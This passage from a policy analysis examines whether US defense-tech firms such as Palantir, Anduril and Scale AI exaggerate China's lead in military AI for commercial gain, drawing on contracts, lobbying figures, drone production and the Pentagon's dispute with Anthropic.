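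The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the company's models could be used also disrupted adoption. Anthropic wanted to restrict their use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month the contractors learned that they could disregard the order for now. The National Security Agency was still allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos model, which agency officials considered important for finding weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon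 case* (October 2026).

In this case the government had already bought the product and used it in a war. The two sides disagreed about who sets limits on it, and faster purchasing would not have settled that. The dispute lends some support to the firms' complaint about Silicon Valley, since more than 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Scharre blames defense leaders for reopening that rift. Pentagon officials reply that the military never lost access to the most advanced AI, so the practical delay may have been small.

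### Comparison by area

The evidence is much firmer in some areas than in others.

| Area | Who appears to be ahead | How firm the judgment is |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | United States, by months | Firm |
| Decision support in use | United States | Fairly firm, but the PLA may have secret systems |
| Drone swarms | Possibly China | Weak |
| Capacity to produce small drones | China, by a wide margin | Firm for factories, weaker for what the PLA owns |

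US experts estimated in August 2026 that China's most advanced AI models were perhaps six months or less behind America's, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. Chinese developers catch up partly by training their systems on the output of American ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that researchers had done this with OpenAI and Anthropic models for defense purposes.

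The same experts thought China was probably years behind in making advanced chips. This could limit its military's use of AI, because a military needs chips both to train models and to run them for many users at once. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was trying to obtain chips designed by Nvidia and AMD. The Trump administration has approved sales of a powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, to China, but none had arrived by April 2026.

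The PLA has published many requests for AI decision-support systems, while the United States has one in daily use. The United States may not keep this lead. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Military Times there was no reason the PLA would not learn from the Iran war and use something similar. Morris and colleagues have already noticed more PLA commentary on AI-enabled warfare.

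Drone swarms are the firms' best evidence for a Chinese lead in military AI itself. Chinese state television reported that in January 2026 a PLA institution tested a swarm in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan told Military Times that the PLA "has taken the lead" in this area, also citing its drone carriers. But one scholar's opinion and a televised test don't show that combat units can fly swarms, especially under jamming. In 2023 and 2024 the PLA was still requesting a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once. Steckler describes swarming as immature even in Ukraine, where both armies use drones constantly, and in January the head of one Ukrainian drone company called progress on swarming "overstated".

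**Production.** Chinese companies make over 80 percent of the world's commercial drones and 90 percent of those sold in the United States. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in America is "literally 100 times more expensive", because US weapons can't use Chinese parts. China now spends more than the United States on military equipment overall, according to a consultancy's estimate in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Commercial market share doesn't measure how many drones the PLA owns or how many of them use AI, but it suggests that China could expand production much faster in a long war. The Pentagon plans to produce 340,000 cheap drones by 2027, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028. Scharre warns that the industry needed to build them "does not yet exist at significant scale".

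## Whether commercial interest shapes the warning

Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI want the Pentagon to respond to China by buying more of what they sell, and critics argue that this interest has shaped the warning. Different critics suggest that those giving the warning are insincere, that they pick alarming evidence, or that officials listen to them too much because of their access. The evidence is stronger for some of these charges than for others, and the warning could be true even if a commercial motive were proven.

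### The critics' case

William Hartung, who studies the arms industry, predicts in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty* (2025) that the approach in Karp's book would bring Palantir and similar firms billions of dollars in public money. He also disputes the premise that AI will decide future wars. American leaders once placed similar hopes in the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" shield against nuclear missiles, and the networked, precision-guided weapons of the Gulf War era. Hartung says such hopes failed because the technology didn't work as advertised, adversaries found cheap countermeasures, or morale and local knowledge decided the war.

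He concludes that AI weapons "will fare no better", but a few selected disappointments can't establish that, and radar and the atomic bomb mattered a great deal. A Quincy Institute brief on private investment in weapons covers some of the same history and calls the results "decidedly mixed", which is easier to defend. Steckler argues that faster strikes did not bring strategic success in the war with Iran, which gives the doubters some support. But if new technology rarely decides wars, a Chinese lead in military AI would also matter less.

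In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) are more concerned with missing safeguards than with motives. Their report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues that many claims about military AI remain untested and that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. They cite a 2018 Army contract with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $22 billion. The Army got no effective prototype and later reassigned the contract to Anduril. They also cite autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine, which were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam.

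A federal law requires some contractors to give the Pentagon certified data on their costs, so it can judge whether a price is fair. Congress raised the threshold to $10 million per contract in 2025, and the law exempts companies that don't usually sell to the military. The Pentagon blames the law for delays, and other opponents say the paperwork keeps new companies out. Toh and Ayoub reply that when the military depends on a single supplier, it has few other ways to check a price. On this view, rules that let the Pentagon buy faster can also let sellers charge more.

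Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that companies and officials are using the arms race with China to boost the technology industry and to "avert safety and security scrutiny" of military AI.

Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that because the Pentagon mostly rents its AI, it has limited control over the models and data that guide decisions about whom to strike. Taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, for example, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Toh and Mullins trace the problem to the outsourcing of past decades, when officials expected commercial competition to make weapons cheaper. Instead, the industry shrank to a handful of dominant firms, and costs did not fall. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data that models learn from. They accept that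 buying commercial technology can save money and bring in useful inventions "when done right".

This objection would apply even if every warning about China were accurate, because a military that urgently needs AI can still negotiate badly for it.

### What the firms stand to gain

The sums have grown quickly:

- In 2025 the Army combined its 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years.
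- For 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to expand access to the Maven Smart System, as Vincent reported in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026). It had earlier planned to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the system through 2029.
- On August 4, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". In it he directed officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for more money through 2028.
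- In March 2026 the Army awarded Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, which brought together more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements.
- Scale AI's best-known Pentagon award, from 2022, had a ceiling of $249 million. Toh and Ayoub report that the Army has also spent more than $100 million on the company's data labeling since 2021.

Most of these figures are upper limits, not actual spending. The U.S. Army describes the $10 billion as the maximum potential value of the Palantir agreement, "not any specific obligations or commitments". It gave the same caution about Anduril's $20 billion (U.S. Army, 2026), which Fortune also reported as a ceiling (Mathews, 2026). Actual sales were much smaller in fiscal 2025, when Palantir earned $903 million from defense contracts and Anduril $912 million, according to Toh and Ayoub. Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion, more than 80 times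 as much as either.

The firms' market value depends heavily on future sales. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anduril's valuation rose from $61 billion in May 2026 to about $90 billion in October, or about 41 times its 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion. Palantir was worth $324 billion in early February. Toh and Ayoub attribute the rising valuations to the companies' projections that their government revenue can grow much further. Investors also have a stake in that growth. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, co-led Anduril's funding round in May. If Washington believes that China is winning, the companies' revenue projections look more plausible, whether or not the speakers intend this.

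Older contractors often have the opposite commercial interest. Lockheed gains if the Pentagon keeps buying crewed jets, so any reassurance from it would deserve as much suspicion as Palantir's warnings. Lockheed and RTX, the second-largest contractor, together spent $22.3 million on lobbying in 2025, compared with $6.1 million for Palantir and Anduril. The newer firms are catching up, with Palantir spending about twice as much as in 2020 and Anduril about three times as much. Relative to defense revenue, Palantir spends roughly 30 times as much as Lockheed, although Palantir also has other federal agencies to lobby.

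### Wang's remedies and Scale AI's products

Wang's 2023 testimony allows a closer test of the charge, because he described both his remedies and his company's products to the same subcommittee.

| What Wang recommended | What Scale AI sold |
|---|---|
| Spend money on labeled data, so that the Pentagon can use the data it now wastes | Data labeling |
| Test AI systems better | Tools for testing AI systems |
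| Start new flagship AI projects | Donovan, plus the labeling and testing that such projects need |
| Train the workforce | No direct match among the products he described |

The close match proves that Scale AI stood to gain if Congress took its founder's advice, but not that the advice was wrong or that Wang gave it for the money. Someone who thinks that bad data holds AI back might well start a data-labeling company and later recommend data labeling to Congress. The table would look the same if Wang had chosen his recommendations to fit Scale AI's products.

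Support from people without his commercial stake is better evidence, and two of the remedies have it. An Army program manager has made the same complaint about unlabeled data, and Toh and Ayoub, who are not allies of the industry, also want more testing. The case for new flagship projects is weaker, because a military can start many projects without getting its units to use the results.

Wang's advice served a whole industry as well as his own company, Scale AI, and did not guarantee that Scale would get the work. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, gave a data-labeling contract worth up to $700 million to a rival, Enabled Intelligence.

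His commercial interest probably matters more to the question of who should prepare the Pentagon's data. The Pentagon could pay companies to do it or, as Toh and Mullins would prefer, build up its own staff. A company that sells data labeling is poorly placed to advise on that choice.

### Are the speakers insincere?

There is little evidence that the warning is insincere. Hartung describes Karp, Luckey and their allies as "convinced" that better technology will bring a golden age of American primacy, and he cites no private remark by any of them that contradicts the public warning. He does quote Karp telling Palantir's investors in February 2025 that whatever is good for America will be "very good for Palantir". The remark shows that Karp sees no conflict between the two, but people who believe in what they sell often think this way.

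Luckey and Wang say that their worry came before the business. The dates fit Wang's account fairly well, since he toured China in about 2019 and the Army's spending on Scale AI's labeling dates from 2021. But he founded the company in 2016, so he already had a product that a military might buy when he made the trip. Founders also have a reason to tell the story in this order, and outsiders can rarely check what someone privately feared years ago.

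Both sides tend to overestimate how much an executive's sincerity matters to whether the warning is accurate, because a sincere executive can misread the evidence on the PLA and a cynical one can still be right. The commercial motive is a good reason to check the figures, and checking them reveals the problems with Wang's spending comparison.

### Do they select alarming evidence?

The charge of selective evidence has stronger support. Both of Wang's spending comparisons made China look further ahead than the evidence warranted, one of them because it left out American spending on autonomous systems. Two mistakes can't establish intent, and Khanna, who had nothing to sell, used a similar ratio. Still, Wang's company supplies the Pentagon, so he should have known that the Pentagon spent heavily on autonomy.

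The firms' defenders can reply that the speakers sometimes concede American strengths. Wang told the subcommittee that the Pentagon has more data than the PLA. Karp and Luckey have said that the United States is ahead in some respects. Palantir's Shyam Sankar told Fox News in July 2026 that "the only threat to AI generating prosperity for America is suicide, not homicide", according to *Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat* (2026). He was more worried about power shortages and opposition to data centers than about China.

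These concessions count against the idea that the speakers hide all good news, but they do fairly little harm to the speakers' commercial interests. Wang argued that the Pentagon wastes its data advantage, and his company sold a way to use it. Sankar was arguing for more data centers, on which Palantir's software depends. He has been much gloomier on military matters. Toh and Ayoub quote him as saying that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China, which he blames on regulation and bureaucracy. Admitting that American forces already appear to use more AI in daily operations than the PLA does would do more to weaken the companies' case for buying their products. Palantir is unusually well placed to judge that, because many of those forces use its software.

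Selection can't explain the whole warning, because researchers with nothing to sell, among them Scharre and Probasco and colleagues, share parts of it. Klon Kitchen, the think-tank witness who appeared beside Wang, submitted a statement titled *AI Is a National Security Lifeline*. These people support the claims that the lead is small or shrinking and that the Pentagon is slow, but not the claim that the PLA already uses more AI than the US military.

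### Do officials listen to them too much?

The firms' access to officials is well documented. Toh and Ayoub give several examples:

- Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, won confirmation as undersecretary of the Army in September 2025 and oversees its acquisition strategy. He has said that he will stay out of most matters affecting Anduril's finances and give up his remaining stock.
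- Sankar serves as a lieutenant colonel in a special Army Reserve unit of technology executives who advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies.
- Andreessen, an early investor in Anduril, advised the second Trump administration on candidates for defense and intelligence posts.

Around the start of October 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weapons. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reported that Musk and Luckey both have roles in the study and that their companies could benefit from its recommendations.

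Technology executives have had access to policymakers in both parties for years. Two of the three witnesses at the 2023 hearing worked for AI companies, and the House Armed Services Committee printed Wang's essay *The AI War and How to Win It* in the record. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had earlier chaired a national commission on AI and security. In 2021 Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law with support from both parties.

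Since February 2026 executives have also had a formal place in the Pentagon's buying process through the Business Operators for National Defense (BOND) program, which brings them in to advise on removing bureaucratic obstacles and delivering weapons sooner. According to Responsible Statecraft, Hegseth says the program has engaged more than 100 industry experts, including 72 former senior executives, and the goal is 250. The outlet expects the program to bring more corruption and inefficiency. In a July letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the people the Pentagon was recruiting from finance, technology and the defense industry might gain "special access" to its decisions at the expense of fair competition (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

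The "Funding Palantir" memo is the closest thing to a visible result of the warning. Two sources told Vincent that BOND had influenced it. Feinberg did not specify which products the money would buy. A Pentagon official called such directives "standard practice" and said the department issues them for many companies, but declined to name another company that had received one through BOND. Feinberg's stated reason was that Palantir helps officials understand delays in making and maintaining munitions. That may be true, but it has little to do with whether China is ahead in AI. The memo is therefore better evidence of Palantir's standing in the Pentagon than of the warning's effect.

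Access alone doesn't show that officials listen too much to the companies. To show that, critics would need to find decisions that the products' performance can't justify, which is hard because of the secrecy around military AI. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, says, "We win based on the merits." The Army also says that its large contract with Anduril will not replace competition for future programs. Palantir can cite American forces' heavy use of Maven in the war with Iran, but Maven has become mandatory, so it would be heavily used even if a rival system were better.

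Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that industry has become influential in national security policy and that leading AI companies present too much regulation as a security liability. Hegseth's orders for faster purchasing resemble what the firms asked for, but he could have reached the same view from the Pentagon's own record of delays. The small sums that appropriators have offered for autonomous warfare also suggest that the firms' influence has limits.
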